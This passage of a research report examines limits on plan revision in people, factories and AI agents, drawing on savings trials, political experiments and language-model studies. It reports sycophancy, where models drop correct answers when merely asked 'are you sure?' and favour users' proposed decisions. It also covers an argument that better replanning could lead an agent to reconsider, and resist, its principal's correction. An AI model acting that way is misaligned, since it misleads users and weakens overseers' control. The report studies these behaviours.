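A factory can also limit how long a disruption lasts by rescheduling so that it later rejoins its original schedule. In 1991 James Bean and colleagues proved that this is the best approach under certain conditions. The distributor's agent could likewise reroute its lorries on Thursday morning and return to the published times by noon. Customers expecting afternoon deliveries could then ignore the change.

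### What simulations cannot show

Pollack describes Tileworld as "obviously, and intentionally, a highly artificial environment". Leaving out the details of real tasks lets researchers change one condition at a time and see its effect. It also makes figures such as the speed of 28 at which cautious agents overtook bold ones depend on the size of the grid and how long the holes last, so nobody can convert them into a number of plan changes per week.

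In Tileworld, nobody relies on the agent's commitments the way the supermarket does when it hires staff to meet the agent. Commitment helps there only by saving the agent's own time, so the experiments can't show how steady an agent should be for other people's sake. The holes also don't respond to the agent, whereas a haulier that learned the agent never reconsidered could raise its prices after the agent had committed to a route.

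Tewari includes other people's reliance only as a penalty whose size must be supplied from outside the model. The model doesn't explain how that reliance arises or how partners would respond to the agent's rule. It also assumes that the harm grows in proportion to the number of actions changed, which Talamadupula and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt.

Tewari did not run any deployed agents. A separate program checked the model's basic claims about thresholds in 1.6 million calculations and found no violations. This shows that the claims follow from the model's assumptions, but it doesn't test whether those assumptions fit real plans. Tewari also compared the model with Fox and colleagues' results and with a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, but did not fit any of the model's quantities to either. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI,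 and discloses that the firm may hold investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

A company that wanted to use the threshold could measure some of its inputs. Its logs would show how much computing repair and replanning take, and it could estimate the loss of quality by occasionally doing both after the same disruption. The logs don't contain the penalty on distance. To set it, the distributor would have to ask the supermarket what an idle shift costs and the hospital how a late crate of fish affects its menu.

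## Experiments and field trials with people

Unlike a Tileworld program, which runs with whatever limit its designer sets, people can refuse a limit or accept it and then break it. Field trials show that they often do. Most of these trials offer people a form of precommitment, such as a locked account or a deposit they can lose, and compare those who receive the offer with those who don't.

### Locked savings and smoking deposits

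In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that stayed locked until a date or balance the client chose, and 202 opened one. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction. The bank would release the money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

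After a year, clients offered the locked account had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about 81 per cent of what they had held before. This estimate is imprecise, and the difference in average savings growth between these clients and a third group, which marketers had encouraged to save in ordinary accounts, could be due to chance. The effect on the number of people who saved more is clearer. The offer made clients 10 percentage points more likely to increase their savings than the control group, and 6 points more likely than the group that received only encouragement.

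Half of the locked accounts never received a second deposit. Of the 62 clients who locked their money until they reached a target balance, only six reached it within the year. But Ashraf and colleagues report that when 110 of the date-locked accounts came due, clients left their savings in 109 of them. Apparently, most clients who kept the commitment until it expired didn't mind it.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which to deposit money for six months. They got the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine; otherwise it went to charity. Eleven per cent accepted. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. The paper discloses that two of the researchers had ties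 to stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

About two thirds of the smokers who signed up failed the test, losing an average of 277 pesos. So for every 100 smokers who received the offer, about 11 signed up, four passed and seven lost their deposits. Since about three more people passed because of the offer, roughly two people lost money for each additional person who passed. Many people would accept that ratio in a program to help smokers quit, but it would be hard to defend in a savings account.

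### A savings contract that most people broke

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a contract that required regular deposits. The trial began with 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines, nearly all of them women, who each had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. A marketer helped them draw up a savings plan, typically for 2,400 pesos over four and a half months. Half of them, chosen at random, could then make the plan binding, and a quarter could lock their savings as in the earlier trial.

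Under the binding plan, clients paid a fixed instalment every week or two and chose their own penalty for defaulting, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos. They could fall two instalments behind and catch up for a fee of 10 pesos. If they fell three behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest.

Twenty-seven per cent accepted the binding plan. By the date they had planned to spend the money, people offered the plan had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, while those offered the lock had saved 148 pesos more. This fits the theoretical result, described earlier, that a minimum level of savings is often the best rule for a tempted saver. But only 51 of the 114 clients who signed completed their plans. The other 63 defaulted, and most lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

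Illnesses and lost jobs do not seem to explain the defaults. Defaults from those causes should have been spread over the whole period, but 35 of the 63 clients stopped paying immediately after the opening deposit, and only ten defaulted after more than five instalments. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 3 per cent a week, too low to account for so many early defaults.

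John suggests that many clients underestimated how tempted they would be to skip instalments, and so chose too small a penalty. Four fifths chose the minimum. A penalty too small to outweigh the temptation is worse than none, because the client skips the instalments and also pays the penalty. The same is true of the revision price in the twenty-period example.

To test this explanation, John measured how well people knew their own weaknesses. John used one set of questions to identify those who were less patient about a reward available now than about one a month away. John also asked people how many of ten free restaurant meals they would ideally eat in the first of two years, and how many they would be tempted to eat. Impatient people who admitted to little temptation were more likely to sign the contract and then default. Those who admitted to more temptation tended to refuse it or, if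 they signed, to choose larger penalties. The second pattern is only suggestive because it comes from about 110 people who had chosen to sign.

### What separates help from harm

John also collected results from other trials in which people could bind themselves.

| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Kept the commitment | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a target amount in a locked account | 28%, including locks with a date | 10% within a year | Savings stay locked |
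| Pay regular savings instalments | 27% | 45% | Usually 150–300 pesos |
| Pass a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 34% | The deposit |
| Never go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Win a bet on losing weight | Unknown | 20% | $143 on average |
| Meet a daily data-entry target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's pay |

Large penalties don't guarantee success, since four out of five people who bet on losing weight failed and forfeited an average of $143. The data-entry workers faced a large penalty too, but they had chosen cautious targets. Their employer also measured their work every day, while the smokers had to resist cigarettes for six months before a single test. The trials differ in so many ways that the table can't show which feature mattered most.

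John also did not assign penalties at random, so nobody knows whether a higher minimum penalty would have kept the 63 defaulters saving or just cost them more. It would probably have deterred some people from signing, which might have been best for them. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Bulletin* (2021), which reviews 12 randomised evaluations of 21 savings products, concludes that no single design suits everyone.

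People who break a commitment aren't always worse off for having made it. Someone who smoked less for five months and then failed the test may still have gained something, but the clients who stopped after their first deposit had saved hardly anything before they paid the penalty.

To limit this harm, a designer could start people on a small commitment and let them increase it once they have kept it. Two thirds of the clients who completed John's plan asked for another, and by then they had some evidence of what they could manage.

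### Are people happier when they can't change their minds?

Limiting revision can also affect how people feel about their choice. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to print photographs and then asked each to keep one of two favourite prints and give up the other. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, and the others had to decide for good. Those who couldn't swap developed a stronger preference for the print they had kept. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, didn't expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

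The students knew the rule before they chose, so those without a second chance may have chosen more carefully. A second study ruled this out, because students learned whether they could exchange an art poster within a month only after they had picked it. The 14 who couldn't exchange it moved their poster up an average of 0.7 places in a ranking of nine, while the 15 who could exchange it barely changed their ranking. In a third study, 66 per cent of 89 students said they would rather be in the group that could change its mind.

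Gilbert and Ebert think that people look for the good in whatever they can't change, while the option to exchange something keeps them looking for faults. They add that an option to revise is still valuable when a choice could turn out to be a serious mistake, though choosing a print or a poster carries little risk of that.

The evidence for the effect is weak. The key comparison in the photography study used about 25 students, and the poster result was only just statistically significant. The photography analysis also left out the one student who asked to swap prints, the person most likely to have benefited from the option.

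Later work mostly agrees. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, says that earlier research had "unequivocally" found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. That word overstates the evidence, since very few studies had compared reversible and irreversible decisions, according to *Having second thoughts*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam. Two papers from the same university look for the cause rather than repeat the original experiments on a larger scale. *Keeping one's options open* found that people who could still change a decision felt more regret and had less working memory available, as if part of their attention were still on the choice. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three more studies of the mental processes involved.

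*Does Choice Change Preferences?* found no support for a related idea long held by psychologists, that merely choosing something makes people like it more. The study was a large online experiment with real money and an analysis plan registered in advance. It used lotteries and didn't vary whether people could change their choices, so it doesn't contradict Gilbert and Ebert, but it suggests that their result needs a test of similar size before anyone designs a rule around it.

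Even if the effect is real, it applies only to the person who makes the choice. A manager who can't change a delivery plan may grow fonder of it, but that doesn't help a supermarket whose delivery comes on the wrong day.

### How the public treats leaders who reverse themselves

Other people can penalize someone for reversing a commitment, even without a contract. Political scientists call the public's penalty for backing down from a threat an audience cost. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response when one country invades another. The president either stays out or threatens to send troops and then doesn't, and the invader succeeds in both versions. Of the Americans surveyed, 49 per cent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33 per cent for the one who stayed out.

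Some of that difference may reflect dislike of the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger added a condition in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. They found that people punish belligerence as well as inconsistency, so the 16-point gap in Tomz's experiment overstates the penalty for changing course.

Presidents lose less public support for backing out of a threat if they give a good reason. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz varied the president's party, other politicians' reactions and the president's explanation. Party and other politicians' reactions made little difference, but the president lost much less support after explaining that new information had shown intervention to be a mistake. Jack Levy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), also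 tested the opposite reversal, in which a president promises to stay out and then sends troops. The public penalised this too, though less than backing out of a threat.

Politicians who change their position on domestic policy face a similar problem. Joshua Robison's experiments in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (2017) show that a satisfactory explanation helps them too. Voters also care about the policy itself, so those who prefer the new position have a reason to welcome the change.

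These experiments measure what people say about an imaginary leader minutes after reading a short description. They don't show how many votes a real reversal would lose, or how the public would react to a leader's fifth reversal justified by new information. Explanations are also easy to give, and the respondents couldn't check them. The distributor's agent could therefore attach a reason to every revision, but its partners should give more weight to reasons they can verify.

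### One binding choice and a count of changes

None of these trials varied how many times people could change their minds. The smokers faced one test, the students could either exchange their choice or not, and the imaginary president reversed course once. John's contract comes closest to a revision budget, because it let clients fall two instalments behind. But they could catch up and fall behind again as often as they liked, so the contract only limited how far behind they could be at any one time. John also didn't compare a limit of two missed instalments with a limit of one or five.

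A bank could test a cap directly by randomly allowing savers zero, one, three or unlimited changes to their instalment or target date. It would need to record the reason for each change to tell whether a tight cap had stopped people from giving in to temptation or from adjusting to a lost job.

The field trials also tested limits that people could refuse, and most people refused them, so the average effects are weak evidence of how a cap would work if a manager imposed it on everyone. The savers and smokers were trying to resist desires they had foreseen, whereas a delivery agent revises its plan mainly because it gets new information. A penalty that helps someone keep saving could discourage the agent from making a change that everyone affected would want.

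## Tests of language models and of agents built on them

An experimenter can test how a language model would answer a question a second time if it had never committed itself to a first answer. The model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives, so if the experimenter deletes the first answer from that text, the model has no memory of it. The experimenter still knows what the answer was and how confident the model was. This test is difficult to run on people because they remember what they have said.

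Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied when models revise their answers. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then repeated the question with advice from a fictitious second language model. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent, and the advice supported the model's first answer, opposed it or was blank. Half of these prompts showed the model its first answer and the rest hid it. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

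### Attached to its own answer but easily swayed

Gemma changed its first answer 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden from it, and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was shown. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85 per cent with the answer hidden and 39 per cent with it shown. When the answer was shown and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence ended up about 21 percentage points too high, although it had received no new information.

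In a separate test, Gemma had to identify which of two numbers was even, and Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. The effect was about as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so Gemma wasn't just relying on the prompt over its training either. But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. The distributor could try asking its agent to review Monday's plan as if another planner had written it, though Kumaran and colleagues didn't test such a review.

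Gemma also gave too much weight to criticism. Under Bayes' rule, when there are only two possible answers, one should switch if the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees is higher than one's confidence in the first answer. Gemma switched far more readily than that. The table shows the confidence below which it usually switched after opposing advice when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule says to switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
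|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed its answer when an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss disagreed, even when it was 75 per cent sure. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only about 10 per cent too far. If a model is 80 per cent sure and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it 37 per cent sure, and it would switch.

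Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice and its bias toward an answer it can see partly cancel out. After opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when it couldn't see that answer and about 9 points too high when it could. Someone who tested it only with its answer visible might conclude that it handled criticism fairly well.

GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same attachment to their own answers. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't check this for o1-preview because OpenAI didn't release the necessary data. They suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential. But deference alone would also make a model overreact to agreement, and Gemma barely did.

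A cap on changes of mind would do little for a model like this. If it could change its answer only once, it might do so on worthless advice and then be unable to accept a good correction. A threshold rule is more promising. Gemma's initial confidence, after a standard adjustment, differed from its actual accuracy by about 9 points on average. A developer could therefore record the model's confidence before any advice arrives and use ordinary code to compare it with the adviser's accuracy. The uncertain robot with an off switch, described earlier, makes the same comparison between its own confidence and the human's reliability. In practice, the hard part would be estimating the adviser's accuracy, which was given as a number in the experiment.

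### "Are you sure?"

Earlier tests challenged models without giving a reason. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that just asking "are you sure?" made ten models change an average of 46 per cent of their answers across seven tasks. Sharma and colleagues later traced such reversals to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* adds that each benchmark for this behaviour uses a fixed number of turns and a fixed form of challenge, and either always or never proposes an alternative answer. A benchmark's results may therefore depend on these choices as well as on the model.

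More recent models still tend to agree with people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. When people described a decision they were considering, every model on average gave more reasons for it than against it, and there was no trend over time. This measures how one-sided a model's first response is, not how often the model would drop a correct answer when challenged, so it can't be compared with the 46 per cent.

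Some challenges to a model's answer are correct, so a low rate of reversals isn't necessarily good. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites *Sycophancy suppression can impair rational updating*, which argues that efforts to make models less deferential should preserve their ability to update. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test made up only of baseless challenges, so a useful test would also include well-founded ones and count errors on each kind separately.

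### Whether models revise beliefs rationally

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a Bayesian reasoner over conversations in which each turn brought new evidence. In one task the model estimated an unknown quantity, and in another it had to use what it had inferred to predict an outcome. Improvements in estimation did not reliably lead to improvements in prediction. An agent might therefore correctly estimate that a haulage firm is on time on 70 per cent of mornings and still give a poor forecast for tomorrow. Asking the agent only how often the firm is on time would not reveal this problem.

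Logicians have a different standard for rational revision, which needs no probabilities. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed rules, now called AGM after their initials, for changing beliefs when new information contradicts them. The rules require an agent to accept the new information, stay consistent and give up no more beliefs than it has to. Mitchell and Wang (2026) report in *Agentic Interpretation* that Jenkins's *AGM-bench*, a 2026 test based on these rules, found that leading language models struggle to revise their beliefs rationally.

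These results, like the finding described earlier that five leading models overreacted to experimental data, give little support to a simple limit on belief changes. The bounds on how much a coherent believer's beliefs swing don't apply to an agent that updates incorrectly. Such an agent needs better updates, and limiting how often it updates wouldn't correct the errors.

### How far ahead to plan

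An agent also has to decide how much of its plan to settle before it has seen everything. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* compares two approaches. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, then looks again. An aggressive agent fills the gaps with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when an action fails.

In the main test, a game, the agent had to collect a coin from a known room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. In some runs, the aggressive agents also received accurate statistics about the buildings, such as that one room lay directly east of another 86 per cent of the time. Three models (Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) each attempted 100 problems. The table gives averages over the three models for agents that wrote their plans directly.

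| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Nearly all the agents found the coin in the end. Without statistics, the aggressive agents saved about half a call per problem in exchange for almost three failures. With statistics, they saved about 40 per cent of the calls, which could be worthwhile if failures do no lasting harm. The study didn't test either kind of task, but it recommends aggressive planning for tasks like browsing a familiar website, where an agent can undo a wrong click, and conservative planning for tasks like running a laboratory procedure.

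By the definitions in this report, the conservative agent hardly ever changed its mind. It went from "no plan yet" to a plan for the next room, then to a plan for the one after, without replacing anything. The aggressive agent had to replace its plan after every failure. But the conservative agent kept its count low by not saying what it would do later, like the learner that answers with a question mark until it is safe to commit. The supermarket needs to know on Monday whether to hire people for Thursday, so it might prefer an aggressive plan that is usually right to a conservative one that stops at Tuesday.

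The aggressive agents also relied too heavily on the statistics. In one version of the test, the model wrote a formal description of the building and a conventional planning program worked out the route. The models often wrote likely connections into this description as certain. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes restored a connection that it had already found to be missing. It contradicted known facts 0.79 times per problem with the statistics, up from 0.47 without them. An agent that treats a forecast as a fact may keep its plan for the wrong reason, and limiting its revisions would make that worse. The study used only accurate statistics, so it doesn't show how much harm misleading ones would do.

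### Repairing a plan or making a new one

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a travel-planning agent to revise an itinerary after a disruption such as a hotel closure or a cancelled train. One combined a language model with a logical solver to make a new plan, another repaired the plan level by level, and the third edited the itinerary locally. No method was best at everything. Yuan and colleagues recommend choosing between them according to how important it is to get a workable plan, stay close to the old one and save computation. This fits the threshold model of replanning described earlier, in which the best choice depends on the damage and on how much other people have relied on the plan.

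Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, studied replanning on real websites. Their agent first divided a task into steps such as filtering a list by price, then carried out each step by clicking and typing. If a step kept failing, the agent could revise its plan once, either continuing from the last successful step or starting again. They tested the agent on 104 tasks, mainly with the small model GPT-5-nano.

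One round of replanning helped the agent complete substantially more tasks, but made its plans less like those of human experts. When the agent wrote its plans in ordinary language, the share of the experts' steps that it matched exactly fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent. When it used a formal planning language, that share fell from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent, and the share of steps it left out rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent. Aghzal and colleagues think the new plans were easier to carry out because the agent had already explored the site. Part of the improvement may also have come from having a second try.

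Judging a revision by how closely the new plan matches an approved one is risky. A manager who rejected plans that looked less like an expert's could have blocked the revisions that made the agent more successful.

The agent's main weakness was in carrying out plans, which more chances to replan wouldn't have fixed. Even with plans written by experts, it completed only 36.4 per cent of the tasks. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and about a tenth of its failures came from repeating the same action more than three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had more trouble carrying out its plans, gained very little from replanning. These are small models from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents.

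### When the user changes the task

A plan may also need to change because the user wants something else. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), by Zou, Miao and colleagues, introduced InterruptBench, a benchmark for such changes in which users interrupt an agent during a long web task. Chowdhury says in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) that the benchmark scores whether the agent eventually adapts, but not whether it reuses work that is still valid.

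Chowdhury studied the second question. When a user changes a request, the agent must decide whether to keep, patch or discard each result it already has. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, then filtered the results by location and then by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews too, all three results are still valid. If the user no longer wants a luxury hotel, the agent should drop the rating filter but can keep the rest. If the user now prefers to be near the airport, the agent has to redo the location filter and everything after it.

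The third request is the hardest to handle one step at a time. The user's wishes about ratings haven't changed, so an agent that looks only at the rating filter would keep its result, even though that result lists hotels in the wrong part of town. Chowdhury proves that any fixed rule that looks only at a step's own requirement will sometimes keep an outdated result or redo valid work. The requirement can be the same whether the step's input is valid or outdated, so any fixed decision is wrong in one of the two cases.

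The solution is to ask the model only once what kind of change the user has made. Ordinary code then follows the recorded links between steps to work out which results are affected. Chowdhury used 188 artificial plans to compare this with asking the model about each step. The table shows how much of the possible saving over a complete restart each method achieved.

| Model | Judges each step alone | Judges each step, knowing whether its inputs are still valid | Classifies the change once |
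|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 15% | 100% |

GPT-4o also kept 30 outdated results when it judged each step separately, but none when it classified the change once.

On a travel benchmark with 1,080 changed requests, an agent that made all the right decisions spent 43 per cent less than one that started again. An agent that kept everything gave wrong answers to a third of the requests. When Chowdhury reworded the changes so that they no longer described exactly what had changed, GPT-4o still achieved 90 per cent of the possible saving by classifying them once. All its mistakes came from the remark "that's more than I need", which it took for a change of preference instead of a request to do less. It therefore redid some valid work but didn't reuse anything outdated.

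The method also worked when the user changed the task repeatedly. In 40 sequences of four changes, an agent that gave every result the right label stayed correct throughout and used 58 per cent of the resources needed to restart each time. If an agent records which parts of its work depend on which instructions, each correction wastes less work, so there is less reason to limit a manager's corrections.

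Another of Chowdhury's tests used GPT-5 and real software tools. After a change of task, GPT-5 succeeded 11 per cent of the time when it started over, and no more often when it kept its completed work and the full record of the conversation. When it kept the work but saw only a short summary of what it had done and what remained, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time. Gemma was also more likely to change its answer when it wasn't shown that answer. The two results may have different causes, since a long conversation can confuse a model in other ways, but both suggest that what an agent sees of its past affects how well it revises.

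Chowdhury wrote the changed requests from templates, or paraphrased them, instead of collecting them from users. The method also relies on an accurate record of what each step depends on. Unlike the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, it doesn't cover actions with effects outside the plan, such as booking a hotel.

### Unstable priorities

An agent that is good at dropping failed plans might also drop the goals behind them. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, argue that a good planner abandons any part of its plan as soon as reconsidering it would change what the planner does next. An agent that applied this test at every level would also reconsider its most general aims, including its commitment to do what its principal wants. If that commitment survives only because the agent never examines it, becoming better at replanning could make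 the agent harder to correct.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the standard formula if necessary. Factoring couldn't work for these equations. The researchers interrupted each model at regular intervals to ask whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, so its behaviour roughly followed its judgement. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

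Another experiment looked for circular preferences among cards in the game Dominion. A player who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will never settle on a card, and could pay for a series of exchanges and end up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had far fewer of these cycles than GPT-3.5. When Lucassen and colleagues pointed one out, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept it.

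Lucassen and colleagues offer two interpretations of this. More capable models may be settling into stable preferences that leave them open to correction, or they may be developing the consistency that would eventually make them resist it. A card game can't distinguish between the two. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from two models that developers have long since replaced, and their answers varied noticeably with the wording of the question about switching. Still, the argument is a good reason to set separate limits for separate levels of a plan. The distributor's agent should be free to reconsider its route but not whether the manager may overrule it.

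Agents can also stray from a task without reconsidering their plan. In the study by Aghzal and colleagues, one action in six took the agent to a website other than the one the task required, often because the agent got stuck and fell back on a general web search. A limit on changes to the plan wouldn't prevent this, because the plan hadn't changed.

### Limits that researchers have built into agents

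Many of these agents already work under some limit on revision, though usually to stop an experiment from running forever or costing too much.

| Limit | Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| At most three corrections to a formal description | *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* | How many corrections the models used |
| 9 to 12 attempts to reach the coin | *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* | Success within the limit |
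| Conservative planning after a set number of failures | *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* | Failures and calls, compared with agents that never switched |
| One round of replanning | Aghzal and colleagues | Success with and without it |
| A fixed number of retractions at each point in a program analysis | Mitchell and Wang | Nothing yet |

The limit of three corrections mattered for only one model. DeepSeek-Flash rarely needed a correction, but Qwen3.8-27B needed about one per problem. Qwen failed to produce a usable description or plan for about one problem in six, even when it had the whole layout of the building. Nobody tested whether a fourth or fifth correction would have helped.

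A tight limit on attempts could also turn a small mistake into a failure. DeepSeek-Flash often forgot to update the agent's location when it wrote conservative descriptions. In the version of the game where it knew the layout, it had only one attempt, and this mistake ended about 30 per cent of its runs. When it didn't know the layout, it made the mistake about 1.5 times per problem but could try again. The two versions differ in more than the number of attempts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

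The rule that made agents conservative after a set number of failures is the most interesting of these limits, because it lets an agent act on assumptions until they prove unreliable. It also prevents switching back and forth, since the change goes only one way. For agents that wrote their own plans, it reduced failures while using almost as few calls as aggressive planning. It worked less well for agents that wrote formal descriptions, and with DeepSeek-Flash it led to more failures than either aggressive or conservative planning alone.

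Counting failures isn't always the best way for an agent to decide when to stop. *Verify, repair, repeat, or stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which Tewari cites, studies when an agent should stop checking and repairing its work if the checks are unreliable. Such an agent could otherwise keep repairing work that was already correct.

### A cap that guarantees an analysis will end

Mitchell and Wang propose a cap on retractions for a system that uses a language model to check software. The system divides a question about a program into separate claims, such as "this component reads its input safely". For each claim, it records the evidence the model has found for and against, rating each side as none, weak or strong. When one judgement changes, the system rechecks the claims that depend on it and sometimes the claims it was based on.

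In the basic version, recorded evidence can only become stronger, and the system never withdraws a claim. The evidence on each side of a claim can rise twice, from none to weak and from weak to strong, so each claim can change at most four times. Mitchell and Wang's example has seven claims, so the analysis must stop after at most 28 changes. The argument resembles the one about learners whose counter must fall with every change of mind.

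But this version can't correct its own errors. If the model mistakenly records a security warning about version 2 of a component as strong evidence against version 3, it can't lower that judgement even after detecting the mistake. Mitchell and Wang therefore suggest allowing a fixed number of downward changes and of withdrawn claims at each point in the program. Each downward change allows at most four more upward ones, so the process must still end. With two downward changes allowed, for example, a single claim could rise at most 12 times.

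The paper also describes an alternative in which the system makes corrections only after the analysis has settled, and then starts another round. This resembles setting revision dates in advance, and it needs a limit on the number of rounds to guarantee that the process ends.

Neither version guarantees a correct result. If the model uses its two downward changes on minor points, it may have to leave a serious mistake in place. Mitchell and Wang have proved that the basic version stops and explained why the capped one would too, but they have not built or tested the system. The best limit on downward changes is therefore unknown, and it probably depends on how often the model misreads its evidence.

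### The experiment still to run

None of the studies described here varied the number of revisions an agent could make while measuring both its reliability and its response to correction. Aghzal and colleagues came closest on reliability, comparing no replanning with one round, but nobody corrected their agent or changed its task. Chowdhury measured the response to up to four changes of instructions in a row, but didn't limit the agent's own revisions. Kumaran and colleagues gave every model one chance to change its answer.

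The tests also leave out the people who rely on an agent's plan. In the coin game, a failed attempt wastes only a few moves, and no one has hired staff or made other arrangements based on what the agent planned to do. The scores therefore don't measure whether an agent that replans successfully has left someone else worse off.

An experiment based on the food distributor's week could give the same delivery plan to agents that may change it zero times, once, three times or as often as they like. In some runs the bridge would close. In others the manager would cancel a contaminated delivery, or a customer would ask "are you sure?" for no reason. Researchers would count late deliveries, idle shifts at the supermarket and genuine orders that the agent refused or delayed. They could test each cap twice, once counting the manager's orders towards it and once exempting them, to measure how much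 the exemption helps and how many more idle shifts it causes.
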